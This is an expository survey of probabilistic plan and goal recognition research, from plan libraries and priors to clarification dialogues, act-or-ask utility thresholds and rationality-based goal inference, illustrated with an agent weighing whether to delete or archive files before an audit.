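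The doubling follows from the assumption that the actor picks at random among the pending actions, but people put things off for reasons. An operator who wants the cabin warm before starting the oxygen generator would act the same way as one who does not want oxygen, and the model would assign a steadily lower probability to this operator wanting it. Goldman and colleagues mention that a designer could make an action more likely the longer it has been pending, but its absence would then be even stronger evidence that the actor does not intend it.

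The absence of an expected action is also weaker evidence when the recogniser cannot see everything. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) extended the model to computer intruders who hide some of their actions, by letting the recogniser add possible unseen actions to the ones it observed. If it observes a break-in and then missing event logs, it infers that the intruder first scanned the system and later deleted the logs, although it observed neither action. With at most three unseen actions allowed, nine sequences fit this evidence, and the recogniser assigns equal probability to data theft and website vandalism.

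An agent with access to only one shared folder is in a similar position. The lack of an archive folder there seems to favour deletion, since a user who wanted an archive might well have created one by now, but the user may have created it on another drive.

### The cost of keeping every explanation

Geib and Goldman developed this approach into PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, the version they published in 2009 represents plans as trees, in which some branches are steps the actor must take and others are alternatives to choose between. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, describe how such a recogniser weighs an explanation, by multiplying three things:

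- the prior probability of each goal in the explanation;
- the probability of each choice of method;
- for each observed action, one divided by the number of steps the actor could have taken at that point.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations. PHATT builds every explanation its library allows, so it does not risk pruning the true one too early. When an action fits an explanation in several ways, PHATT copies the explanation and tries each way separately.

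The number of copies grows quickly. Geib and colleagues tested PHATT on a library of 100 goals, with nine observed actions per case. When the steps had a fixed order, PHATT took 41 milliseconds on average. When the steps could come in any order, it had not finished after several minutes. Their new algorithm, Yappr, stored each explanation more compactly and took about 16 seconds on the unordered plans. People tidying a folder seldom follow a fixed order, so an agent that did not prune would often face the slower, unordered case.

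Even a complete set of explanations covers only the plans in the library. To handle unknown plans, Geib and colleagues let any single action be a goal in itself. The recogniser can then always explain the observed actions, but an explanation made up of isolated actions doesn't identify their purpose.

### Where the priors come from

All these methods require a prior probability for each goal, meaning how likely it is before any evidence is considered. In 1989 Charniak and Goldman wrote that they would like to collect statistics for their probabilities but had "no idea how to go about doing this". Two years later, Carroll and Charniak intended to estimate them from a large collection of stories annotated with the characters' plans. The prior for supermarket shopping would be the number of supermarket-shopping plans divided by the total number of plans. These priors suit a program that reads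 stories, but they would be a poor basis for judging a real stranger with a gun, because bank robberies are much more common in fiction than in real life.

Later work mostly leaves the question to the system's user. The 2008 algorithm must be given a prior for each goal, and it treats all methods as equally likely. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) still simulate an actor who chooses a method and then an order of steps, and they include the prior in the problem statement: "Given Prior, the remaining challenge is to calculate the likelihood". The recogniser in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also starts from an explicit prior over goals.

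Rough priors are sometimes good enough. Carroll and Charniak suggested this after finding that the right explanations usually scored at least ten times higher than the wrong ones. The margin is even wider in the gun-and-bank case, but in the audit request deletion led archiving by only 54 per cent to 42. If 54 of the 1,000 invented users had wanted an archive instead of deletion, archiving would have been the more probable explanation. An agent would need to know its users' habits to within about five percentage points, and it would first have to decide whether the relevant users are everyone, the staff of this company or this one person.

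Counting past requests is not enough to estimate the prior, because the prior concerns what people wanted and a log records only what they asked for and what the agent did. Someone would have to assign a goal to each request, and if the agent did this by guessing, its past misreadings would carry over into the priors it used later.

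## Deciding when ambiguity matters and when to ask (1991–2014)

A recogniser that cannot tell which of two plans a person has can still answer the person's question if the right answer is the same for both plans. In *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* (1991), van Beek and Cohen built an algorithm on this idea for systems that answer questions. Earlier systems of this kind relied on the recogniser to return a single plan. Their algorithm keeps every plan that fits the question and asks the user about them only if the plans call for different answers.

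### Asking only when the answers differ

Suppose a student asks an advice system, "Can I drop numerical analysis?" The system finds three plans that would explain the question, then checks each one for faults.

| Why the student wants to drop the course | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| To avoid failing it | It won't work, because the student is already failing and the withdrawal will count as a fail |
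| To avoid an uninteresting professor | Switching to another section of the course is better |
| To resolve a timetable clash | Switching to another section of the course is better |

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find every plan in the library that fits the user's question.
2. Label each plan as faultless or with its fault. The possible faults are that a precondition fails, that the timing is inconsistent, or that a better plan exists.
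3. If all the plans have the same label, answer the question, and mention the fault if there is one.
4. If the labels differ, group the plans by label and ask a yes-or-no question that separates one group from the rest. Discard the plans that the reply rules out, then return to step 3.

The system picks the group that needs the shortest question. Here that is the first plan, so the system asks, "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If the student says yes, the system warns that dropping the course will not prevent the fail. If the student says no, two plans remain, but they have the same fault, so the system replies without finding out which one the student has in mind. It says that the student can drop the course but that switching sections is a better way to deal with a dull professor or a clash.

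The wording of the question matters too. Van Beek and Cohen point out that a cook who hears "What are you making?" can give the unhelpful reply "dinner". A more specific question can also go wrong. In *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Response Generation*, a 1990 version of the work, they imagine a student who wants to take numerical analysis, either as an elective for a BA or as a required course for a BSc. If the system asks whether the course is required, a BA student who mistakenly thinks so will say yes, and the system will conclude that the student is taking a BSc. Asking about the degree first avoids this, because students are less likely to be mistaken about that.

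If the algorithm's list of faults leaves one out, two plans that need different answers can get the same label. Van Beek and Cohen restricted the list to faults that are easy to detect and left open how many more a system should look for before replying. Suppose the agent in the audit case checks only whether it has permission to change the files. Archiving and deleting both pass, so the agent doesn't ask which one the user wants. An agent that acts on requests would need to compare what it would do under each reading, including whether it could undo the result.

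### A question or a repair

Sandra Carberry, whose own advice system committed to a single plan, objected to this much questioning. Van Beek and Cohen quote Carberry's view that a system will seem "unintelligent, obtuse, and uncooperative" if it engages in lengthy clarification. The alternative is to guess and correct the guess if it is wrong. Carberry's *User Models* (1986) had already presented a four-phase approach to cases where the plan the system inferred differs from the user's. But van Beek and Cohen objected that Carberry had not specified how a conversation to repair a wrong guess would go, and they suspected that designing one would be difficult.

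They argued mainly that a wrong guess makes more work for the user than a yes-or-no question, which is easy to answer. After a wrong guess, the user in effect has to do plan recognition on the system, working out from its reply which plan it assumed and then noticing that this is not their own. Suppose the student wants to avoid failing, but the system guesses a timetable clash and recommends switching sections. The student may take this as good general advice and switch to another section of a course they are about to fail.

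The rules that systems used to guess plans were also unreliable. In *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition* (1996), van Beek found that four of these rules, including Kautz's preference for fewer plans, are justified by probability only if plans that share a step are equally likely.

Carberry objected to lengthy clarification, and that objection is much weaker if one question is usually enough. In *A Framework for Soliciting Clarification from Users During Plan Recognition* (1994), Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek looked for ways to ask fewer questions. In one example, a student asks whether to enrol in a computing course, and 40 plans fit. Two of them, both for computing science degrees, are faultless, and the other 38 share a fault. A system that works down from the top of the plan library asks about the degree, then the area of science, then the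 department. A system that tries only to separate the faultless plans from the faulty ones asks just whether the student intends to enter the computing science department. Either answer shows whether the student's plan is faulty, even though a "no" leaves 38 plans open.

Cohen and colleagues used this shortcut only when there were three groups or fewer, because jumping around the library could make a longer series of questions hard to follow. They also proposed that a system stop asking questions once it finds a serious fault. If a cook is planning a meat dish for a vegetarian guest, the system should point this out before asking which cut of steak the cook plans to use.

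Neither side had shown which approach users preferred. Van Beek and Cohen called the advantage of clarification a hypothesis, and three years later Cohen and colleagues still listed trying the dialogues on sample users as a next step. Their answer to Carberry therefore rests on worked examples, all of which assume a complete library of plans.

The algorithm also ignores how likely each plan is when it decides whether to ask. A plan with a probability of one in a thousand triggers a question if its label differs from the others, and the algorithm treats a minor inconvenience the same as a disaster. Van Beek and Cohen suggested using probability to choose which question to ask, but deciding whether to ask requires weighing both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

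### Experts who confirmed their own wrong guesses

Eric Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers worked on that decision in the Lumière project, which began in 1993. They wanted software to infer what help its users needed. Before building a model, they tested how well people could do this. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese et al., 1998) describes experiments in which users worked on tasks in Excel while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen. The expert didn't know the tasks and could type advice, which appeared on a second monitor beside the user. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

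The experts could identify users' goals, but they found it difficult and were usually uncertain. Bad advice did more harm than the researchers might have hoped, given that users knew the system was experimental. Users read the advice carefully and often began trying the features it described, even when it didn't fit their task. When the expert saw this, they concluded that their guess had been right and gave more similar advice, which led the user further from the task.

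The experts treated the user's response as independent confirmation, although their own advice had caused it. If 90 per cent of users try a recommended feature whether or not it suits their goal, seeing a user try it should not change the estimated probability that the user has that goal. A language-model agent could make the same mistake if it proposes deleting some files and the user, trusting it, starts selecting files to delete.

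With practice, the experts improved. They gave less advice, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...". That phrasing addresses part of van Beek and Cohen's worry about wrong guesses, because the user can see which goal the adviser has in mind.

The prototype for Excel used a Bayesian network covering about 40 kinds of problem. It estimated what the user needed and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. Searching through several menus and then pausing raised this probability, but the network also allowed that something unrelated might have distracted the user. Older actions gradually counted for less. When the probability of wanting help passed a threshold, a small window offered advice, and if the user ignored it, the window closed with a brief apology. Users could move the threshold with a slider.

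### What the Office Assistant kept

In January 1997 Microsoft released a product based on this research, the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip. Horvitz and colleagues report that the Assistant covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each Office program, but its models were shallower. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not consider their skill. It used only a few recent actions, and when the user typed a question, it ignored those actions.

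Microsoft also left out the part that decided when to interrupt. The Bayesian system ran only when the user asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the research, Horvitz explains that the Office team used fairly simple rules to bring up unrequested tips. When the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

Horvitz had a motive for separating the research from the product, but the 1998 paper had already reported that the Assistant did not use the probability that a user needed help to decide when to offer it. Complaints about the Assistant's interruptions are therefore poor evidence against probability thresholds. They are not evidence for thresholds either, because Microsoft never gave Office users a version that used them.

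### The threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. Several concern uncertainty about the user's goals: the software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, ask about important uncertainties, be easy to stop, and do less when unsure. Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

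Should LookOut open the calendar without being asked? Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, in this case scheduling a meeting. The system can take the action A or leave it, and the user either has the goal or does not, so there are four outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

- u(A,G): the system acts and the user wanted it to.
- u(A,¬G): the system acts and the user did not want it to.
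- u(¬A,G): the system does nothing, although the user wanted it to act.
- u(¬A,¬G): the system does nothing, as the user wanted.

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

At the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, the two are equal. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

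p* · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and the second is the harm of acting when the user does not. Writing b for the benefit and c for the harm, and assuming that both are positive, we get

p* = c / (b + c)

The system should act if p is above this value. If an unwanted calendar does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If the user is concentrating on something else and the interruption does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.8. The threshold can be lower if the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more when the system fails to help.

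LookOut's users could set the utilities or choose the thresholds directly. A user who chooses a threshold implicitly judges how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Setting it at 0.9, for example, means treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed opportunity to help.

Asking is a third option, with its own utilities for when the user has the goal and when they do not. Its utility is usually lower than that of acting correctly without asking, because it takes up the user's time, but higher than that of doing something the user did not want. This typically produces two thresholds on the probability that the user has the goal. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. If the utility of asking is too low, the middle range disappears. A university course by Mutlu teaches the three options as "Act, Ask, or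 Wait".

LookOut could also provide only part of its service. If it could not identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user take over. Doing nothing was a natural default for LookOut because the user had not asked it for anything, but a user who sends an agent a request expects a result. An agent's default could therefore be a similarly limited, cautious action, such as archiving the files in the audit case.

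### Putting payoffs on the audit request

Leaving concealment aside for now, suppose the user who wrote "clear out the old reports before the audit" wants the files either deleted or archived. Let p be the probability that the user wants them deleted. The payoffs below are invented.

| What the agent does | User wants deletion | User wants an archive | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −90 | 100p − 90 |
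| Archive | 6 | 10 | 10 − 4p |
| Ask, then do the right thing | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Archiving still scores 6 points when the user wanted deletion, because someone can delete the files later. Asking loses 2 points for the user's time and annoyance, and it scores 8 only if the user understands the question and the agent carries out the answer correctly.

Archiving and asking are equally good when 10 − 4p = 8, so the lower threshold is 0.5. Deleting and asking are equally good when 100p − 90 = 8, so the upper threshold is 0.98. The agent should archive when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.98, and delete when p is above 0.98.

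In the earlier example, deletion had a posterior of 54 per cent and archiving 42. Without concealment, that makes p about 0.56. Asking then has an expected value of 8, archiving about 7.8 and deleting −34. Deleting is by far the worst choice, even though deletion is the most likely goal. The agent should ask, although archiving without asking would be nearly as good.

The same numbers can illustrate the dispute with Carberry. If questions annoy the user so much that asking scores only 6, the agent should never ask. It should archive up to a probability of about 0.96 and delete above that. Van Beek and Cohen were concerned about the harm from a wrong guess, which is the −90 in the table. If a wrong deletion scored only −10, because the company had good backups, the agent could delete without asking once p passed 0.9. How often an agent should ask therefore depends on how much harm a wrong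 guess would do in that job, as well as on how much its users dislike questions.

The calculation works only if the agent's probability is accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.7, but the agent believes it is 0.99. The agent calculates an expected payoff of 9 for deleting and 8 for asking, so it deletes. The true expected payoff of deleting is −20, which is 28 points worse than asking, and three in every ten users lose files they wanted to keep.

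Overconfidence does not always do this much damage. If the agent assigns a goal a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7, it still asks, and the user is no worse off. Underconfidence also does little harm here. An agent that assigns 0.7 when the true probability is 0.99 asks an unnecessary question and gets 8 instead of 9. The harmful mistake is to be wrongly certain about an action the agent can't undo. This mistake is also hard to detect in testing, because a goal with a probability of 0.97, which calls for a question, produces only two more wrong guesses per hundred requests than one with a probability of 0.99, which does not.

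### When an unlikely goal is dangerous

Concealment had a posterior of only 4 per cent, so a recogniser that reports just the most likely goal would omit it. Yet helping someone destroy evidence could do far more damage than archiving the wrong files. *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) proposed a method for such cases, called utility-based plan recognition. The recogniser multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the harm to the observer if it were true, and ranks the hypotheses by the result.

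In a later chapter, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka give the example of an airport passenger who bends down. The observer can't see whether the passenger is picking something up or putting it down. The model gives picking up a probability of 60 per cent and putting down 40 per cent. Putting a suitcase down has a cost of 10, because the passenger might leave it there, and picking one up has a cost of zero. The expected cost is 4 for putting down and 0 for picking up, so the recogniser ranks putting down first, although it is less likely.

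Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's method improves on RESC, an earlier program for simulated air combat that always chose the most dangerous interpretation of an opponent's actions. If an opponent's turn could mean either running away or firing a missile, RESC chose the missile, however improbable. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka argue that their method can ignore a dangerous hypothesis if it is unlikely enough.

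The ranking alone does not achieve this when the harmless hypotheses have zero cost. If the chance that the passenger was putting something down were one in a million, the expected cost would be 0.00001, which is above zero, so that hypothesis would still rank first. A separate threshold prevents an alarm, because the system calls behaviour suspicious only when the expected cost of the top hypothesis is high enough. The result therefore depends on where someone sets that threshold.

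Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka recognise that hostile plans are rare, so an observer who considers every unlikely hypothesis raises many false alarms, while one who ignores the unlikely ones misses real threats. They tested their method on 200 simulated drivers, of whom 100 zigzagged between lanes and 100 drove safely. The system added up the expected cost of each driver's movements over 20 observations. With the alarm threshold at 50, it caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the safe ones.

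That would be a good result if half of all drivers were dangerous, as in the test. But if one in 1,000 were dangerous, then among 100,000 drivers the system would flag all 100 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so only about one in eleven flagged drivers would be dangerous. Longer observation could make this worse. Because the costs in the test were never negative, a driver's total could never fall, and a threshold suited to 20 observations might eventually flag more safe drivers. An agent that worked for the same person for years and added up small suspicions this way would have a similar problem.

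The expected costs also leave out the harm that a false alarm does to an innocent person, which Horvitz's threshold can include. Suppose the agent in the audit case is deciding whether to report the user for hiding evidence. Of the 142 users who made the request, 6 were hiding something and 136 were not. Reporting them all is worthwhile only if the good of catching one person who is hiding evidence outweighs the harm of wrongly reporting nearly 23 innocent people. Few companies would accept that trade-off for a request to tidy a folder.

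Looking up the company's retention policy before deleting anything is much easier to justify. It barely inconveniences an innocent user, so even a 4 per cent chance of concealment may be reason enough. Asking "Do you want these permanently deleted?" would not help in the same way, because someone hiding evidence and someone following the retention rules would both say yes.

The serious harm that concealment could cause is a reason to check, but it does not make concealment more likely, so the agent should not assume that the top-ranked hypothesis about the user is true.

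## Assuming the actor plans well, and the overconfidence that follows (2009–2026)

Since 2009, many recognisers have calculated the probability of a goal by assuming that the actor plans well, so actions that would be wasteful for a goal count as evidence against it. With this assumption, designers do not have to write out every plan in advance. But it can also lead a recogniser to assign a very high probability to a goal when the actor's behaviour makes little sense.

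### Planners in place of plan libraries

In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the plan library with a planner. The designer only has to describe the possible actions and list the candidate goals. The planner generates plans for each goal as needed, including plans the designer didn't anticipate.

The rule keeps a goal only if at least one of its lowest-cost plans includes the observed actions in the right order. The planner checks this by finding the lowest cost of reaching the goal, then the lowest cost of reaching it with the observed actions included in that order. If the two costs are equal, the goal stays.

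In one example, an actor is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The actor lifts T off A, lifts R off E, and then picks T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word has 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes those three. "Year" doesn't need a T, so picking it up again would be wasted effort if that were the goal.

The 2009 rule rejects a goal if the actor takes any unnecessary steps on the way to it. Ramírez and Geffner showed this a year later with a "noisy walk" on an 11 by 11 grid. The actor starts at the bottom and takes a roundabout route to E, one of six possible goals. No shortest route to any of the six includes all the actor's steps, so the rule rejects every goal, even the one the actor reached. This empty result gives no prediction, but it does show that the assumption of good planning has failed.

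### Turning wasted effort into a probability

To rank the goals instead of rejecting them, Ramírez and Geffner compared two costs for each goal G. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations O, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Writing Δ for the first minus the second, their 2010 formula is

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

The odds of the observations under a goal therefore fall exponentially with the extra cost of complying with them. Solving for the likelihood gives

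P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

and Bayes' rule combines this with the priors. After six steps of the noisy walk, the extra cost is about 0.83 for goal C and 3.17 for goal A. If β is 1, the likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.04, so with equal priors C is about seven and a half times as probable as A.

The parameter β sets how strongly the recogniser assumes that the actor avoids waste. When β is 0.1, the same two likelihoods are 0.48 and 0.42, so C is only slightly ahead. According to *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), Ramírez's thesis explained that a smaller β weakens the assumption of rationality, but both the thesis and the published code set β to 1.

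That choice matters because the cost of an action has no natural unit. Suppose the user in the audit case copied 40 reports to another drive before making the request. Copying is necessary for archiving them there, but wasted effort if the user wants them gone. If the recogniser counts 40 actions at a cost of 1 each, the copying favours archiving by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. If it counts selecting and copying all the files as one action, the same copying favours archiving by less than 4 to 1. With 40 actions and a β of 0.1, the ratio is about 56 to 1.

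The formula also counts only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and the observations fit one of them, the formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more accurate. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation.

They tested the method on six kinds of problem, using two measures. Q is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those ranked most likely. S is the average number of goals ranked most likely. A good recogniser needs both a high Q and an S close to 1, because one that ranked every goal equally would always have a perfect Q.

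| Problem | Candidate goals | Actions seen | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 10% | 1 | 6 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 100% | 1 | 1.13 |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

These results come from a planner that always finds an optimal plan and took 20 minutes or more on each block problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but when given only 10 per cent of the actions, it never ranked the right word first.

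Neither measure tests whether the probabilities are accurate. A recogniser that gives the true goal a probability of 40 per cent gets the same score as one that gives it 99 per cent, as long as that goal ranks first. In four of the six kinds of problem, the hidden plans were optimal, so most of the tests covered actors who plan well.

### The same idea as a theory of people

Psychologists were developing a similar account of how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer has a rough model of how goals lead to plans and uses it with Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions. They assumed a "principle of rationality", the expectation that others will plan approximately rationally, given their beliefs, to achieve their goals. Their method computes the value of every action in every situation for every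 goal, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's needs only two planner runs per goal.

In 2007 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested several such models against human judgments in two experiments. In one, people judged the actor's goal while the action unfolded, and in the other they judged it afterwards. Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, report that the initial model did not match people's answers, but two later versions did, one that let the actor change goals along the way and one that allowed for subgoals. People therefore seem to expect others to act sensibly, but not to head straight for one fixed goal.

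### The actor who walks in circles

Masters and Sardina examined what the 2010 formula does when the actor stops acting sensibly. In their example, an actor on a grid with three possible goals walks straight towards the first, but partway there starts walking in loops that return to the same square. The loops bring the actor no closer to any goal, so a recogniser should become less sure which one the actor is pursuing. With β at 1, the formula instead raises the probability of the first goal from 0.9693 to 0.9842 after one loop. With β at 0.1, the probability rises from 0.42 to 0.47, then to 0.48 with further loops.

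The cause is the conversion from odds to probabilities. The published figures imply that, before the loop, the path's extra cost is zero for the first goal and about 4.1 for the second. The odds of the observations are then 1 to 1 under the first goal and about 1 to 63 under the second, which convert to probabilities of 1/2 and about 1/64. The conversion halves the figure for the first goal and hardly changes the other, so the first goal comes out 32 times as likely as the second instead of 63 times.

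A loop adds the same cost whichever goal the actor has. If it adds 10, the odds fall to about 1 to 22,000 under the first goal and 1 to 1.4 million under the second. Odds this long almost equal the probability, so converting them to probabilities no longer reduces the first goal's lead. The first goal is now 63 times as likely as the second.

Both likelihoods are now tiny, because an actor with either goal would almost never walk like this. How small they are is the most useful information in the calculation, but it is lost when Bayes' rule makes the posteriors add up to one. The 2009 rule would have rejected all three goals.

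The rise from 0.9693 to 0.9842 is small, but it crosses 0.98, the threshold for deleting without asking in the audit example. A pointless detour could therefore be enough to make an agent delete without asking.

Masters and Sardina prove that the formula's confidence increases whenever the actor wastes the same amount of effort with respect to every goal. The journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, notes that even slight waste has this effect, though the effect may be noticeable only when the actor is highly irrational.

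A zigzagging actor causes a more obvious problem. In the second example, the actor heads for the first goal and then swerves repeatedly. With β at 1, the formula gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 at one point and the first goal 0.995 about six steps later. An agent that acted as soon as a goal reached 0.98 would act on the third goal just before the actor turned away from it.

Vered and colleagues had proposed a different formula, which divides the cost of the cheapest plan for a goal by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations. It is too cautious at first, giving the first goal only 0.45 when the actor is walking straight towards it. As the actor wastes more effort, the formula increasingly favours the furthest goal, because a detour is a smaller share of a long journey. If one goal is 10 steps from the start and another is 20, a detour that adds 30 steps gives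 them scores of 10/40 and 20/50, so the more distant goal ranks higher.

### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

To correct this, a recogniser has to detect irrational behaviour without knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina illustrate the difficulty with a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful for two of those dishes but sensible for the third, so it doesn't show that the cook is irrational. Heating the oven is wasteful for all three, as is the sequence of getting out a frying pan, peeling potatoes and opening a can of soup.

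Their rationality measure, RM, uses Vered and colleagues' ratio but takes its highest value across the goals:

RM = max over G of [cheapest cost of G / cheapest cost of G including O]

If the actor is on an optimal path to at least one goal, RM is 1. It falls only when the behaviour is wasteful for every goal. The new formula then uses RM to set β:

P(G | O) = α · P(G) · e^(−βΔ), where β = RM^γ

The constant γ controls how quickly confidence drops, and Masters and Sardina set it to 2 in their examples. They also leave out the conversion from odds to probabilities, so a loop can't raise confidence. With that change alone, the first goal would stay at 0.9842, so the recogniser's confidence falls only because β does.

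After one loop, the shortest route to the first goal is about 41 per cent as long as the shortest route that includes the loop. RM is therefore 0.41 and β is its square, about 0.16. The probability of the first goal changes as follows:

| Visit to the same square | 2010 formula, β = 1 | 2010 formula, β = 0.1 | Self-adjusting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9693 | 0.4200 | 0.9842 |
| Second | 0.9842 | 0.4656 | 0.5752 |
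| Third | 0.9842 | 0.4789 | 0.4295 |
| Tenth | 0.9842 | 0.4820 | 0.3383 |

By the tenth visit, the three goals are almost equally likely. On the zigzag path, the gap between the most and least likely goals at the last point shrinks from 0.58 to 0.07. The goals' ranking never changes, so an agent that uses only the top-ranked goal would not benefit from the repair.

Confidence now moves in the right direction, but Masters and Sardina do not test whether it moves by the right amount. Someone still has to choose γ, and they leave the question of how confidence should recover once an actor seems to be back on track for later work. The measure also depends on the list of goals. If an actor walks straight past a listed goal on the way to an unlisted one, their RM is 1 until they pass the listed goal, and the recogniser's confidence is at its maximum. Similarly, a cook who heats the oven may be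 acting perfectly rationally to bake bread when bread is not on the list.

Flattening the evidence also makes the priors more important. If a user's behaviour fits none of the three readings of the audit request, the self-adjusting formula moves the probability of each reading back towards its prior. The probability of concealment returns to about 2 per cent with the priors used earlier, but moves towards 33 per cent with equal priors. An agent with equal priors would therefore start to suspect the user of a crime because the user seemed muddled.

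### How people read inefficient movements

People can quickly recognise the goal of a movement that is far from efficient. Treger and Kaminka describe an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one. The arm followed 14 paths, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. People were quickest on the paths that stayed furthest from the other object, which were the straight path for one object and the most curved path for the other.

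Treger and Kaminka simulated the movements and recorded when several recognisers settled on the right object. They calculated R², the share of the variation in people's response times that a recogniser's times accounted for. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, Vered and colleagues' formula, and one by Masters and Sardina that uses only the latest observation all scored 0.39. For one of the two objects, the score was 0.09. The self-adjusting formula would do no better on this test, because it ranks the goals in the same order and so would settle on the right object at the same moment.

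One possible explanation is that a path that bends away from an object soon rules that object out. Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can easily infer its goal. But a formula for legibility by Dragan and colleagues scored only 0.05. Treger and Kaminka suggest instead that people remembered the paths from earlier trials and compared each new movement with them. They built a recogniser that finds the closest path in a library of known paths and assumes efficient movement from there to the goal. If the library has no similar path, the recogniser uses efficiency alone. This hybrid scored 0.69 when the library held all 14 paths, and 0.80 when they left out the path being observed.

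They designed the hybrid to explain these results, and the experiment used only 14 paths. Still, it is good evidence that efficiency is only part of what people use to infer goals. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) adds two more cues, timing and whether a goal is achievable. People gave most weight to actions, but these cues also affected their judgments when the actions were uninformative. A model that included these cues matched people's judgments better than existing algorithms did.

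Matching human judgment is a doubtful target for an agent, though, because people are overconfident too. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon and stuck with it after the evidence pointed elsewhere. To imitate such an observer, Masters and colleagues recalculated the noisy walk, using the probabilities after each step as the priors for the next. The wrong goal, D, then remained more probable than E even after the actor had reached E.

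This happens because the likelihood at each step already covers the whole path from the start, so multiplying it into the previous estimate counts the early steps again every time. A language-model agent could make the same mistake if it reread a whole conversation at every turn and combined its new estimate with its previous one. Suppose deletion and archiving were equally likely beforehand, and the user's request favours deletion by 2 to 1. The probability of deletion should be 67 per cent, but an agent that counted the request five times would estimate it at 97 per cent.

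### Modelling the actor's mistakes

It makes sense for a recogniser to lower its confidence when it cannot explain a person's behaviour, but some inefficient behaviour has an explanation, such as a mistake. A recogniser cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so recent models each assume a particular kind of mistake.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor with limited foresight, who plans only so far ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. In one example, the actor wants a blue gem behind locked doors but uses a key on the nearest door without first collecting the other keys the route requires, and gets stuck. The 2010 formula assumes that the actor can always reach the goal, so it cannot infer a goal that the actor has just made unreachable. The 2020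 system infers that the actor wanted the blue gem.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten such paths. The system's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a model in which actors know the best action but sometimes choose another at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which five people played the actor instead of a simulation. Three-quarters of the way through, the system ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem problems and 73 per cent of the block-spelling problems.

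An actor may also plan well from a false belief, like the user who thinks the shared folder has backups. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting, one source of false beliefs. Its simulated actor looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, the actor has a fixed chance of forgetting what it saw. When that chance is 40 per cent, the actor looks several times before leaving. When it is 70 per cent, the actor sets off, forgets and goes back to check.

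Going back looks like one of Masters and Sardina's pointless loops. A recogniser that models forgetting can treat it as a sign of poor memory, whereas the rationality measure would only lower the recogniser's confidence. After 45 observed steps, the error in Zhu and colleagues' estimate of the actor's forgetfulness had fallen by 90 per cent. But they gave the recogniser the correct model of how memory fails and tested it only on simulated actors. Even with the correct model, the recogniser took time to distinguish a 40 per cent chance of forgetting from a 60 per cent chance, because both can lead to the same actions.

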